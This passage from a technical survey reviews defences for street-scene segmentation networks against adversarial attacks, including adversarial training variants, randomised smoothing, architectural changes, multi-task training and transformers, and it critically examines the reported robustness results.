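On street scenes, the extra work of localised smoothing gave no better certificates than an ordinary smoothing baseline with the same number of samples. With 6,400 samples per pixel, it was ahead only for networks with an mIoU below 11%, which are too inaccurate for driving. The paper suggests this was because the networks had trained on a different kind of noise, or because the grid did not match how the network uses the surrounding parts of the image.

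Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, cite a time of 1,204 seconds (about 20 minutes) per image for the localised method. They consider even ordinary smoothing unusable at present for systems that need an answer in less than a second. Their alternative limits how much any change in the input can alter the network's output, and they report that it produces comparable certificates about 600 times faster than smoothing.

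## Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the training images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network on the result. All the extra computation takes place before the vehicle is on the road, so the network runs only once per frame, like an undefended one, whereas randomised smoothing needs more than a hundred runs. This defence has held up best in image classification, but it has done far worse on street scenes, where the best-known adversarially trained networks for Cityscapes turned out to have practically no robustness.

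### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst perturbed version of each image:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network, x an image, y its hand-made labels and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation δ within the budget ε that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the defender's, averaged over the training data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so a short attack stands in for it. One training step then goes as follows:

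1. Load a batch of images. Halmosi and colleagues used 16 at a time, and for Cityscapes they cut random squares of 449 × 449 pixels out of half-size images.
2. Attack the images for k steps, using the network's current weights.
3. Put together the batch for training, either from attacked images only or from a mixture of attacked and clean ones.
4. Compute the loss against the correct labels and adjust the weights to lower it, treating the perturbations as fixed.

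The perturbations are useless once the weights they were made for change, so the next training step starts with new ones. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or four times as much with three steps and eight times as much with seven.

The results below depend heavily on the defender's choice of inner attack, training images and initial weights. A weak inner attack teaches the network to resist only weak attacks. Adding steps makes the attack stronger but slows training. Mixing in clean images is meant to protect performance on ordinary frames, but the network may then never properly learn to handle attacked ones. The encoder's initial weights usually come from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and such a classifier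 is normally not robust.

### DDC-AT: a separate branch for fragile pixels

*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) was the first broad study of adversarial training for segmentation. Its baseline method attacks half the images in every batch with three steps of an iterated attack. The attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under 8/255. The step size is 0.01, so three steps are exactly enough to reach that limit.

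On Cityscapes, this baseline lowered a PSPNet's mIoU on clean images from 74.6% to 69.0%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to pixels near a decision boundary, whose labels flip under attack. The clean and attacked versions of such a pixel have very different representations in the network's last layers, and it is hard to train those layers on both at once.

During training, the DDC-AT defence gives the network three branches on top of a shared encoder. It marks a pixel as fragile if its predicted label differs between the clean image and the attacked one, and a mask branch learns to predict which pixels these are. The main branch trains on all attacked pixels and on the clean pixels that are not fragile, while an auxiliary branch trains on the fragile clean pixels. As fragile pixels become more stable, they move to the main branch. By the end of training hardly any are left in the auxiliary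 branch, so the defender can discard both extra branches and deploy only the main one.

DDC-AT brought the score on clean images back up to 71.7%. Under attacks of two, four and six steps, the PSPNet trained with DDC-AT had an mIoU of 50.2%, 34.7% and 28.7%, compared with 26.2%, 5.5% and 2.1% for an undefended network. The baseline scored two to four points below DDC-AT under each attack.

The score under attack fell by another six points between the fourth step and the sixth. Xu and colleagues wrongly took the six-step results to be close to the lowest an attack could reach, because on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC, going to 10 or 20 steps changed the scores by no more than 2.5 points. Croce and colleagues attacked the DDC-AT network for PASCAL VOC with their SEA ensemble and cut its pixel accuracy to 0.2% with a budget of 2/255, about a quarter of the budget used in its training.

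### SegPGD-AT: a stronger inner attack

Gu and colleagues kept the half-attacked batches and replaced the inner attack with SegPGD, which gives correctly labelled pixels more weight than wrongly labelled ones. This suits training, where the attack runs for only a few steps. In a three-step attack, the wrong pixels get weights of 0, 1/6 and 1/3, while the correct ones get 1, 5/6 and 2/3.

Networks were trained against SegPGD with either three or seven attack steps. On PASCAL VOC, the seven-step PSPNet had an mIoU of 74.5% on clean images and 17.0% after 100 steps of SegPGD at 8/255. This test used more attack steps than earlier tests of DDC-AT, but it used the same attack as the network's training. The networks are not public, so other researchers have had to train their own copies.

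### What survived ten attacks

Halmosi and colleagues doubted these results because the segmentation networks seemed to become robust with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images, whereas robust image classifiers reliably lose some. They tested the public DDC-AT and baseline networks, SegPGD versions they trained with Gu's code, and networks they trained on fully attacked batches. They evaluated all of them with the ten-attack protocol at 8/255.

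The table gives the scores for PSPNet on Cityscapes, in per cent, as clean / robust.

| Training | Attacked share of batch | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 93.09 / 0.00 | 66.28 / 0.00 | 52.57 / 0.00 |
| DDC-AT | Half | 92.80 / 0.01 | 63.90 / 0.01 | 50.97 / 0.01 |
| PGD | Half | 92.52 / 0.03 | 61.85 / 0.04 | 49.14 / 0.02 |
| SegPGD | Half | 91.77 / 0.01 | 59.71 / 0.01 | 47.27 / 0.01 |
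| PGD | Whole | 83.83 / 51.45 | 32.74 / 16.37 | 33.13 / 17.64 |
| SegPGD | Whole | 83.32 / 69.84 | 31.19 / 20.29 | 32.41 / 22.67 |

Every network trained on batches in which half the images were attacked scored practically zero on every measure. The results for DeepLabv3, another common segmentation network, were nearly identical. Halmosi's SegPGD-AT networks used the same configuration as the three-step PGD networks, so the table does not show how a seven-step version would have done.

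Attacking every image in the training batch made a large difference, and only then did the choice of inner attack matter much. Training with SegPGD on fully attacked batches gave the network 18 points more pixel accuracy and 4 points more mIoU than training with PGD, but it had no advantage over PGD when only half the batch was attacked. Halmosi and colleagues did not test shares between half and the whole batch, which they acknowledge as a gap, so these data don't show how large a share is needed for robustness.

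Networks trained with half their images attacked may still offer some protection against a weaker attacker. Xu and colleagues attacked PSPNet with perturbations computed on a hardened DeepLabv3. After six steps, the network trained with DDC-AT kept an mIoU of 32.3%, against 3.3% without a defence, though six steps are few for this kind of attack too. *SegPAR* (2026) describes an attacker who sees only the final labels and changes a limited number of pixels. Both DDC-AT and Xu's baseline resisted such attacks much better on Cityscapes than on PASCAL VOC. The paper tentatively attributes this to the larger images in Cityscapes, which give the attacker more places to search. If so, the protection comes partly from the search being slow, and an attacker who has the network's weights doesn't have to search this way.

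### Why 70% of the pixels can be right when mIoU is 20%

The last network in the table still labels 69.84% of pixels correctly under attack, but its class-wise mIoU is 20.29%. Pixel accuracy makes the result look better because road, buildings and sky fill most of a street image, while mIoU counts all 19 classes equally.

Pixel accuracy can be much higher than mIoU, as a made-up example shows. A network that segments five large classes with an IoU of 77% each, and gets nothing right in the other 14, has an mIoU of 5 × 77 / 19, or 20.3%. If those five classes cover most of the image, its pixel accuracy can easily be around 70%. The real losses are surely less neatly divided, but with an mIoU this low and a pixel accuracy this high, the hardened network must get almost nothing right in many of the small classes. Its mIoU is only about ten points above the score that Cordts and colleagues got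 without looking at the image.

Much of this damage comes from the training rather than the attack. On clean images, the network's mIoU is 31.19%, less than half that of the undefended network, while its pixel accuracy is only ten points lower. Adversarial training makes the task harder, and the loss is averaged over pixels. A network that cannot learn every class well therefore reduces the loss most by classifying road pixels correctly, since bicycles cover only a few hundred pixels and barely affect the average. This is probably what happened, although the experiment did not test it.

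PASCAL VOC, where background makes up 74% of the pixels, provides more direct evidence. On clean images, a PSPNet trained entirely on SegPGD-attacked images classified 79.12% of all pixels correctly, but only 38.46% when background was excluded. Under attack, its accuracy without background was 9.06%. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that such networks mostly learn to predict and protect the background.

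### PIR-AT: starting from a robust classifier

The networks that did best in these tests differ from the others in their initial weights. For PIR-AT, Croce and colleagues take the encoder from an ImageNet classifier that was itself adversarially trained, add a decoder with random weights, and train the whole network on batches in which every image has been attacked. They use plain cross-entropy as the attack's loss because the losses they had designed for testing gave no improvement when used in training.

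They trained at a budget of 4/255, the usual one for robust ImageNet classifiers, and tested at larger budgets too. The table shows their results on PASCAL VOC for a network with a UPerNet decoder and a small ConvNeXt encoder, both modern designs. Scores are pixel accuracy / mIoU in per cent, and robust scores are those under SEA. Training compute is given in units of one ordinary training epoch (one pass through the training images) and calculated as epochs × (k + 1).

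| Initial encoder | Attack steps k | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
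| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, robustness depends on the initial encoder. Starting from an ordinary encoder gives no robustness, even though every batch was fully attacked, so fully attacked batches are not sufficient. Starting from a robust encoder gives 50.2% pixel accuracy at 8/255. An ordinary encoder can catch up, but it needs 300 epochs, so the robust one shortens training by up to a factor of six. With five attack steps, 50 epochs from a robust encoder and 300 from an ordinary one work about equally well, with the longer run half a point ahead in mIoU at 8/255. The robust encoder therefore seems to shorten training without improving the final result. On ADE20K, it shortened training by a factor of four.

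These compute figures exclude training the robust classifier. Croce and colleagues could leave that out because robust classifiers for common encoders are free to download. A carmaker with its own small encoder would have to train one first, which might cancel much of the saving in compute.

PIR-AT has 71.7% pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC at 8/255, where DDC-AT has 0.0%, but a program that labelled every pixel as background would get about 74% under any attack. That program's mIoU would be only 3.5% (74/21), however, and PIR-AT has 34.6%, so the network is clearly recognising objects. When Halmosi and colleagues left out the background, PIR-AT's pixel accuracy was 86.39% on clean images and 52.99% under their ten attacks, so about half of the object pixels kept their correct label. A version with a larger encoder kept 55.50%. These results are for everyday photographs, and Croce and colleagues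 trained no network on street scenes.

### Large objects survive and small ones vanish

The object pixels that PIR-AT protects seem to be mostly in large objects, which would explain why its mIoU under the ten attacks is 32.8% class-wise but only 13.2% image-wise. On the same dataset, the fully attacked SegPGD version of PSPNet scored 5.9% class-wise, less than a fifth of PIR-AT's score, but about the same image-wise, at 13.3%. In one pair of examples, the attack deleted small birds completely but left much of a large bird in place.

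Halmosi and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the gap, supported by the label maps they looked at. They did not sort objects by size and measure each group.

A pedestrian 60 metres away, where the vehicle still has time to brake, covers only a few hundred pixels. If adversarial training on street scenes has the same bias, that pedestrian would be among the first things to disappear from the segmentation under attack, and the loss would barely lower the robust score. This is inferred from photographs of birds and other everyday objects, and no test on road scenes has shown it.

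On Cityscapes, the fully attacked networks scored slightly higher image-wise than class-wise. This result does not show the bias, but it is only weak evidence against it. A street scene often contains one pedestrian close by and several far off, and the IoU for that image pools all their pixels, so a network could miss every distant pedestrian and still get a respectable score by finding the near one. A proper test would group pedestrians by their height in pixels and report what share of each group the network still finds under attack. Cityscapes outlines each person and vehicle separately, so this test would need no new data.

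### Newer inner attacks, and how hard anyone has tested them

Since 2025, work on street scenes has mostly gone into improving the attacks that generate the training images. *RP-PGD* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the pixels by their history during the attack. Pixels that have been correct at every step so far get most of the weight at first. Pixels that were correct on the clean image but have flipped at some point gain weight as the attack goes on, to keep them from flipping back. Pixels that were wrong from the start get a small fixed weight, because fewer than 1% of them returned to the correct label in a 100-step run. A second term in the loss makes the network's internal representations of different classes more alike, which weakens the distinctions the last layer relies on.

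EroSeg-AT, which Song and colleagues published in January 2026, trains on an attack that starts with uncertain pixels and then adds more stable ones. It first targets correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 80%. This threshold rises to 91% at the first update, 96% at the second and 98% at the third. Objects get a weight of 0.7 and background gets 0.3.

Song and colleagues trained networks with each of these attacks and compared the networks on Cityscapes at 8/255. The table shows some of their results, as mIoU in per cent, for training with seven attack steps. PGD-10 and PGD-20 are plain PGD attacks of 10 and 20 steps.

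| Training | DeepLabv3: clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PSPNet: clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.09 | 4.04 | 1.54 | 59.23 | 6.12 | 2.75 |
| PGD | 46.69 | 30.61 | 21.92 | 49.58 | 29.57 | 20.70 |
| SegPGD | 45.04 | 28.90 | 20.01 | 44.25 | 24.57 | 15.98 |
| RP-PGD | 50.54 | 32.84 | 24.62 | 50.03 | 30.08 | 20.87 |
| EroSeg | 50.94 | 33.06 | 25.41 | 51.58 | 31.55 | 21.39 |

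EroSeg-AT scores highest of the hardened networks in every column, but its lead over RP-PGD is often less than a point, and Song and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated training runs. Its clearest gain over plain PGD is four points, on clean images with DeepLabv3. SegPGD does worse than PGD in these results, whereas Halmosi and colleagues found the opposite when every image in the training batch was attacked.

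The larger problem is that the tests were weak. The longest attack that Song and colleagues reported against the hardened networks was 20 steps of plain cross-entropy. The only other one was an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which did less damage. The EroSeg-trained PSPNet lost another ten points when the attack went from 10 to 20 steps, so its score was still falling steeply. The step size may have weakened the tests further. The paper lists a value of 0.001 for α, which usually stands for step size. If the test attacks also used that value, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, then 20 steps could change a colour value by at most about 5 brightness levels, less than the 8 the attacker was allowed.

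The training objective is also a reason for doubt, because it adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones. Zhang and colleagues likewise mix attacked images into clean data. Both methods resemble training on half-attacked batches, which gave no robustness in the Halmosi tests. A seven-step attack and better pixel weights may or may not have fixed that. Until someone tests these networks with SEA or the ten-attack protocol, 25% and 21% are upper bounds, and the true figures could be much lower.

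In the meantime, there are few other robust networks to compare against. In May 2026, Matyasko and colleagues still used the DDC-AT version of PSPNet as their strongest robust network for Cityscapes. This is the "trained" network whose pixel accuracy their attacks pushed below 5% at a budget of 1/255. For PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, they used networks of the PIR-AT type. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which compared published results for the hardened PSPNet and PIR-AT, found that training can make segmentation somewhat more reliable, but that a significant gap remains.

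The most worthwhile experiment seems to be training a robust ImageNet encoder on fully attacked Cityscapes batches for long enough, then testing with SEA. All the parts have been available since 2024.

### Training images with the fragile features removed

Adversarial training changes the images again at every step. Another approach is to change the training set once and then train on it as usual. It is based on a 2019 argument by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues that images contain two kinds of features that help predict the class. Robust features, such as an animal's ears, still indicate the right class after a small perturbation. Non-robust features are faint patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. A network trained on images without the non-robust features should not come to depend on them.

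Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, tried this for vehicles on forest tracks and rough ground. They merged two off-road datasets into 1,442 images with ten classes and trained two segmentation networks, U-Net and LinkNet. The recipe for the new training set has three parts:

1. Train a network adversarially, and remove its output layer. What remains, g, turns an image into an internal description that should contain mainly robust features.
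2. For each training image x, start from a different image z taken at random from the training set. Change z step by step until its description matches that of x, that is, minimise ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂.
3. Store the result with the labels of x.

Faint patterns in x that g ignores cannot enter the new image, because the procedure never copies x itself. The procedure is harder to apply to segmentation than to classification. The new image keeps x's label for every pixel, so each boundary between track and grass must be in exactly the right place.

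Networks trained on the new images reached an IoU of 68% to 72% on them, about the same as ordinary training had reached on the originals. On original validation images they scored only 57% to 60%, compared with 69% after ordinary training, and their validation loss was five to eight times as high. Deoli and colleagues inspected the label maps and found that the networks did not segment the images properly, despite the respectable scores. They blame the small dataset and the vague boundaries between off-road classes.

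They also did not attack these networks, so the experiment shows how much the method reduces performance on clean images but not whether it improves robustness.

They attacked both the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks with two versions of PGD, one limiting the change to each colour value and the other limiting the total size of the perturbation. Under the per-value attack, U-Net's IoU was 39% after ordinary training and 56% after adversarial training against the same attack. But an undefended LinkNet still had 58%. Undefended networks normally collapse under a strong white-box attack, so this one was probably too weak to test the defences well. Adversarial training also reduced U-Net's validation IoU from 69% to 52%, a usual drawback of the method.

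### The price on clean images

A vehicle will rarely, if ever, meet an attack, but adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean frames. On Cityscapes, the SegPGD network trained only on attacked images loses 35 points of clean mIoU and gains 20 points under attack. If a share a of all frames is under attack, the average score is roughly 66.28 × (1 − a) with ordinary training and 31.19 × (1 − a) + 20.29 × a with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network has the higher average only if more than 63% of the frames are under attack.

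The same calculation for PIR-AT on PASCAL VOC gives a much lower break-even point. Halmosi and colleagues measured a clean mIoU of 72.49% for the ordinary network and 72.09% for the hardened one, which scores 32.79% under attack. The defence therefore improves average mIoU once about 1.2% of the images are attacked. Average mIoU is a crude guide to safety, because one missed pedestrian can matter more than many slightly misplaced kerbs, but the gap between 63% and 1.2% is too large for that to explain.

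It is hard to tell which of the two results is closer to what a road network could achieve, because the experiments differ in almost everything: dataset, encoder, initial weights, number of attack steps, and perturbation budget in training (8/255 for Cityscapes, 4/255 for PIR-AT). The Cityscapes networks also used training settings that Xu and colleagues had chosen for half-attacked batches, which may suit fully attacked ones badly. PSPNet on PASCAL VOC allows a somewhat closer comparison. The fully attacked SegPGD version had a clean mIoU of 23.3% and a robust mIoU of 5.9%. Croce's PIR-AT version had 68.9% and 11.2%, on slightly different crops and against fewer attacks. Better training thus seems to have improved both scores, and the defence can probably work without losing as much as the 35 points lost on Cityscapes.

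Robust models still lose accuracy on clean images. PIR-AT's PSPNet was about seven points below DDC-AT's on clean images, and the robust ConvNeXt classifier that PIR-AT starts from gets 72.7% of ImageNet right, against 80.9% for the ordinary version. Among the segmentation networks that Halmosi and colleagues tested on Cityscapes, every network that kept its clean mIoU close to normal had no robustness left under the ten attacks. The attacks used to test a hardened street network therefore deserve a closer check when it reports almost no loss on clean images. Under such checks, PIR-AT has so far held up on pixel accuracy and class-wise mIoU, but its image-wise score, where small objects count, fell from 74.1% to 13.2%.

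## Changing the structure of the network

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but keeps its layers. If robustness also depends on the layers, a carmaker could make its network somewhat more robust by choosing a different design, perhaps without losing accuracy on clean images. Researchers first compared existing designs, then began to add layers, outputs and constraints meant to resist attacks.

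### The first comparison of designs

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tests eight undefended network designs under attack, on PASCAL VOC and on half-size Cityscapes images. It measures robustness as the share of its clean-image IoU that a network keeps under attack.

Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, were generally more robust. The most direct evidence comes from FCN8, an older network that Arnab and colleagues tested with two encoders. Under an iterated attack at ε = 8, it kept 15.2% of its IoU with a VGG encoder, which has no residual connections, and 26.4% with a ResNet encoder, which has them. Size mattered less than earlier work on classifiers had suggested. ICNet (30 MB) and E-Net (1.5 MB) were often about as robust as Dilated-Net (513 MB). PSPNet was the most accurate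 network on clean images, but the most robust was a version of Deeplab v2 that processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and uses the most confident prediction for each pixel.

Arnab and colleagues attributed the advantage of using several scales to perturbations losing much of their effect when resized. A perturbation computed for the half-size branch of Deeplab v2 did no measurable damage to the full-size branch, and one computed for the full-size branch left the half-size branch with 97% of its IoU. But a single perturbation computed for all three scales at once left the half-size branch with 20.0%, the full-size branch with 16.8% and the complete network with 21.5%. The full-size branch kept 15.5% when attacked on its own, so using three scales gained only six points, compared with 15 under the single-step FGSM attack.

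Other changes to the image gave the same result. Recompressing each attacked image as a JPEG of random quality raised the network's IoU on PASCAL VOC from 15.5% to 47.7%. The IoU fell back to 19.7% when the attacker averaged the gradient over ten random recompressions.

### Why conditional random fields seemed to help

Many segmentation networks of the time ended in a conditional random field, or CRF, a step that encourages pixels with similar positions and colours to share a label. CRF-RNN, which adds a CRF to FCN8, withstood untargeted attacks markedly better than FCN8. Arnab and colleagues tested whether smoothing explained the difference, since a perturbation looks like fine noise and a CRF suppresses isolated errors. Increasing the amount of smoothing did not increase robustness.

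Robustness rose with the network's confidence. Its predictions had an average confidence of 99.1% with the CRF and 95.2% without it. A correct pixel's influence on the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to 1 − p_y, so a typical one has about 0.009 of the maximum influence with the CRF and 0.048 without. FGSM uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so shrinking every contribution equally would not weaken the attack. But pixels that are already misclassified keep nearly their full influence, and they probably dominate the sum even more when the correct predictions are so confident.

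This is gradient masking, and Arnab and colleagues got around it in two ways. First, they computed the perturbation on FCN8 without the CRF and applied it to CRF-RNN, where it did more damage than a white-box attack on the whole system. Second, they ran targeted attacks towards the least likely class, which make the loss high and its gradient strong. Against these attacks, CRF-RNN was barely more robust than FCN8.

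### What later attacks changed

Arnab and colleagues recommended networks such as Deeplab v2 for safety-critical uses because of their "inherent robustness". Later results undermine that advice. Their iterated attack took only ten steps at ε = 8, and the differences they measured are small compared with the damage stronger attacks do to any undefended network. Halmosi's ten attacks left an ordinary PSPNet, which has a ResNet encoder, with no correctly labelled pixels.

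Newer residual encoders have not fixed this. Croce and colleagues ran SEA on a normally trained UPerNet with a ConvNeXt encoder, which also has residual connections. Its pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC fell from 93.4% to 70.0% at a budget of 0.25/255, to 31.1% at 0.5/255 and to 4.9% at 1/255. They did not test the multi-scale Deeplab v2, so its ranking among undefended networks may still hold, but the ranking is of little use if every network in it fails.

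The account of CRFs has held up much better, and it anticipated the later checks for gradient masking.

### Denoising inside the network

An image filter removes noise before the network can amplify it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, put the filter inside the network. They looked at feature maps, the grids of internal signals that show where a learned pattern occurs in the image. The strong signals lay mostly on the object in a clean image, but in an attacked image they were also scattered over irrelevant areas, even though the pixels had changed only slightly. The group could see this noise but found no reliable way to measure it across different networks.

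Their denoising block takes a feature map and replaces the signals at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight f is larger where the signals at i and j are similar, and C scales the result. This is non-local means applied to features instead of colours. The averaging also removes useful detail, so the block passes y through a small learned layer and adds the result to the original x. Training determines how much of the denoised version to mix in.

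Xie's group added four such blocks to ResNet-152, an image classifier, and trained the whole network on attacked ImageNet images. Each training step used a 30-step attack, and training took 52 hours on 128 graphics cards even without the blocks. Against a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels, accuracy was 52.5% without the blocks and 55.7% with them. After 2,000 attack steps, the network with the blocks still had 42.6% accuracy.

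The result under the ten-step attack was double the previous best of 27.9%. Nearly all of that improvement came from better adversarial training, and the blocks added 3.2 points. The attacks were also targeted at a random wrong class, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that accept any wrong class. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the blocks reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly, but that denoising can remove information the classifier needs.

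That risk is probably greater on a street, where the network has to find the outline of every object. Larger images also need more computation. At an eighth of the original width and height, the feature map of a 224 × 224 photograph has 784 positions, or about 600,000 pairs to compare. A full Cityscapes image has 32,768 positions and about a billion pairs. One of Xie's variants uses a simple product as the weight, and reordering its multiplications avoids comparing every pair. The only evidence here is still the small gain in classification, so a carmaker would need to repeat the experiment on a segmentation network before relying on this defence.

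### Training one network for several tasks

A vehicle must estimate how far away objects are as well as identify them. A multi-task network shares one encoder between these tasks and gives each its own decoder. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued that this design also makes the network harder to attack.

Their argument concerns an attacker who wants to damage all M tasks at once and therefore follows the average of their gradients. If the gradients are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average length of their sum divided by M falls in proportion to 1/√M. Four unrelated tasks would halve the network's vulnerability to very small perturbations. Real tasks are related, however. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, Mao's general formula becomes

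vulnerability ∝ √( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

With ρ = 0.5, four tasks reduce vulnerability to 79% of its single-task value, and no number of tasks can reduce it below 71%.

Mao and colleagues also treat each pixel of a segmentation as a task, and use the formula to explain why segmentation networks seemed harder to attack than classifiers. But undefended networks collapse under SEA, so having a task per pixel gives them little protection. The cancellation argument also doesn't cover an attacker who wants to ruin the segmentation and doesn't care about the distance estimates.

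They therefore tested that attacker separately. On reduced Cityscapes images, they trained one network only to segment and another to also reconstruct the input image. The extra task raised clean mIoU from 48.6% to 49.6%. Under 100-step attacks at ε = 4, it raised mIoU from 10.2% to 11.2% against PGD and from 5.0% to 6.2% against Houdini, an attack that targets mIoU directly.

Adversarial training helped far more than the extra task, raising the score under Houdini to 17.1% on its own. Adding distance estimation to adversarial training raised that score to 19.5%. It also raised clean mIoU from 42.0% to 43.3%, which recovered a little of the accuracy lost through adversarial training. An extra task therefore seems more useful as a supplement to adversarial training than as a substitute for it.

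### More tasks, or just more images?

*Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt, 2020) reported much larger gains from distance estimation. Training needs no distance labels. The network estimates the distance of every pixel in a video frame, and a second network estimates how the camera moved. These estimates are used to predict how neighbouring frames would look from the current viewpoint, and the prediction error is the loss for distance estimation. The defender discards the distance decoder before deployment, so the defence adds no computation in the vehicle.

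The table shows how much of its clean mIoU each network kept on Cityscapes under FGSM, in per cent.

| Training | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 63.8 | 51.0 | 29.6 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Segmentation and distance | 73.6 | 63.5 | 52.2 | 31.9 | 14.5 |

Clean mIoU also rose, from 63.5% to 67.4%. The gain at ε = 4 was about 16 points of mIoU, compared with 0.4 points for Mao's reconstruction task under the same attack and budget.

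Part of the difference may come from the training images. Klingner's distance task used 28,937 frames from KITTI, another set of driving recordings, on top of the 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images. In one version, the shared encoder received no gradient from the distance task, so it could not learn from that task. Clean mIoU was still higher than with segmentation alone, because the KITTI images had affected the statistics that the encoder uses to normalise its signals. Klingner and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes at least partly from the wider variety of images. This hardly matters to a carmaker with plenty of unlabelled video, but it weakens the evidence that the second task itself makes the network robust.

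FGSM is also a weak test. The network trained on both tasks did better under PGD too, but no one has reported its results under SEA or a similar set of attacks.

The most direct challenge came in 2022, when Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks on 935 combinations of up to 11 tasks, using indoor scenes. They confirmed Mao's findings when they limited the total size of the perturbation. Extra tasks did not reliably help when they instead limited the change to each colour value, the usual limit in tests of segmentation, or when the perturbation budget was above 4/255. With the larger ResNet encoders, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts.

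Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. Adding a vulnerable task can make the whole system worse. In their tests, giving vulnerable tasks less weight helped greatly against ordinary PGD but not against attacks that adapted to the weights. A later method, *GAT* (2023), combines guided multi-task learning with adversarial training and reached 56.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, though this result is also for classification. For street scenes, the evidence supports trying distance estimation alongside adversarial training and comparing the result with a network that has access to the same images.

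### Do transformers fare better?

Convolutional layers combine each part of the image with its immediate surroundings. A transformer divides the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. If perturbations exploit the local filters of convolutional networks, transformers might resist them better.

Croce and colleagues compared both kinds of network under strong attacks. They trained the networks on attacked ADE20K images, starting from robust classifiers, and tested them with SEA. Scores are pixel accuracy / mIoU in per cent.

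| Budget | UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | Segmenter with ViT-S (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.5 / 31.7 | 69.1 / 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 55.3 / 14.9 |
| 8/255 | 26.4 / 4.9 | 33.3 / 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 3.1 / 0.4 | 8.9 / 1.1 |

The transformer's pixel accuracy is seven points higher at 8/255, but it scores lower on clean images, and its mIoU is lower at 4/255, the budget used in training. The networks differ in their decoders as well as their encoders, so the transformer's advantage at 8/255 may not be due to attention.

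Two convolutional networks can differ much more than this. On PASCAL VOC at 8/255, Croce's hardened PSPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder kept 50.6% pixel accuracy, 21 points less than UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T trained with the same number of attack steps and epochs. A carmaker with an old convolutional design might therefore gain a lot of robustness from a newer one without switching to transformers.

Earlier reports that transformers are robust may partly reflect better training. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who compared a transformer classifier with a convolutional one of similar size. When they trained the convolutional network with the transformer's recipe, the two were equally robust to adversarial attacks. The transformer still did better on unfamiliar kinds of images, which is a separate advantage for a vehicle.

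Weak attacks can also make one transformer look more robust than another. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, Mask2Former seemed slightly more robust than other segmentation networks after 20 steps of PGD, but only because attacking it took more steps. After 40 steps at 2/255 on ADE20K, its mIoU was 0.35%, against 3.8% for SegFormer, another transformer.

SegFormer's robustness on Cityscapes depends on the attack. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), SegFormer withstood untargeted FGSM better than the convolutional network. Under a targeted attack, however, the performance of the version trained on the original images dropped steeply once ε exceeded 2. The single patch in *OmniPatch* worked against both transformers and convolutional networks, so an attacker may not need to know which kind the vehicle uses.

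Transformers allow a structural defence that convolutional networks don't. They process an image as a list of tokens, one per patch, and a defender can add extra tokens with learned values. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) added such tokens to DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer. White-box attacks on the original model ruined its segmentations, and the added tokens greatly reduced the damage. But the defence assumes that the tokens stay secret, and the attacks were designed without taking them into account. Someone who extracts the network from a car would presumably extract the tokens too, so the experiment does not show how well the defence works against an attacker who knows them.

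### A limit on how fast the output can change

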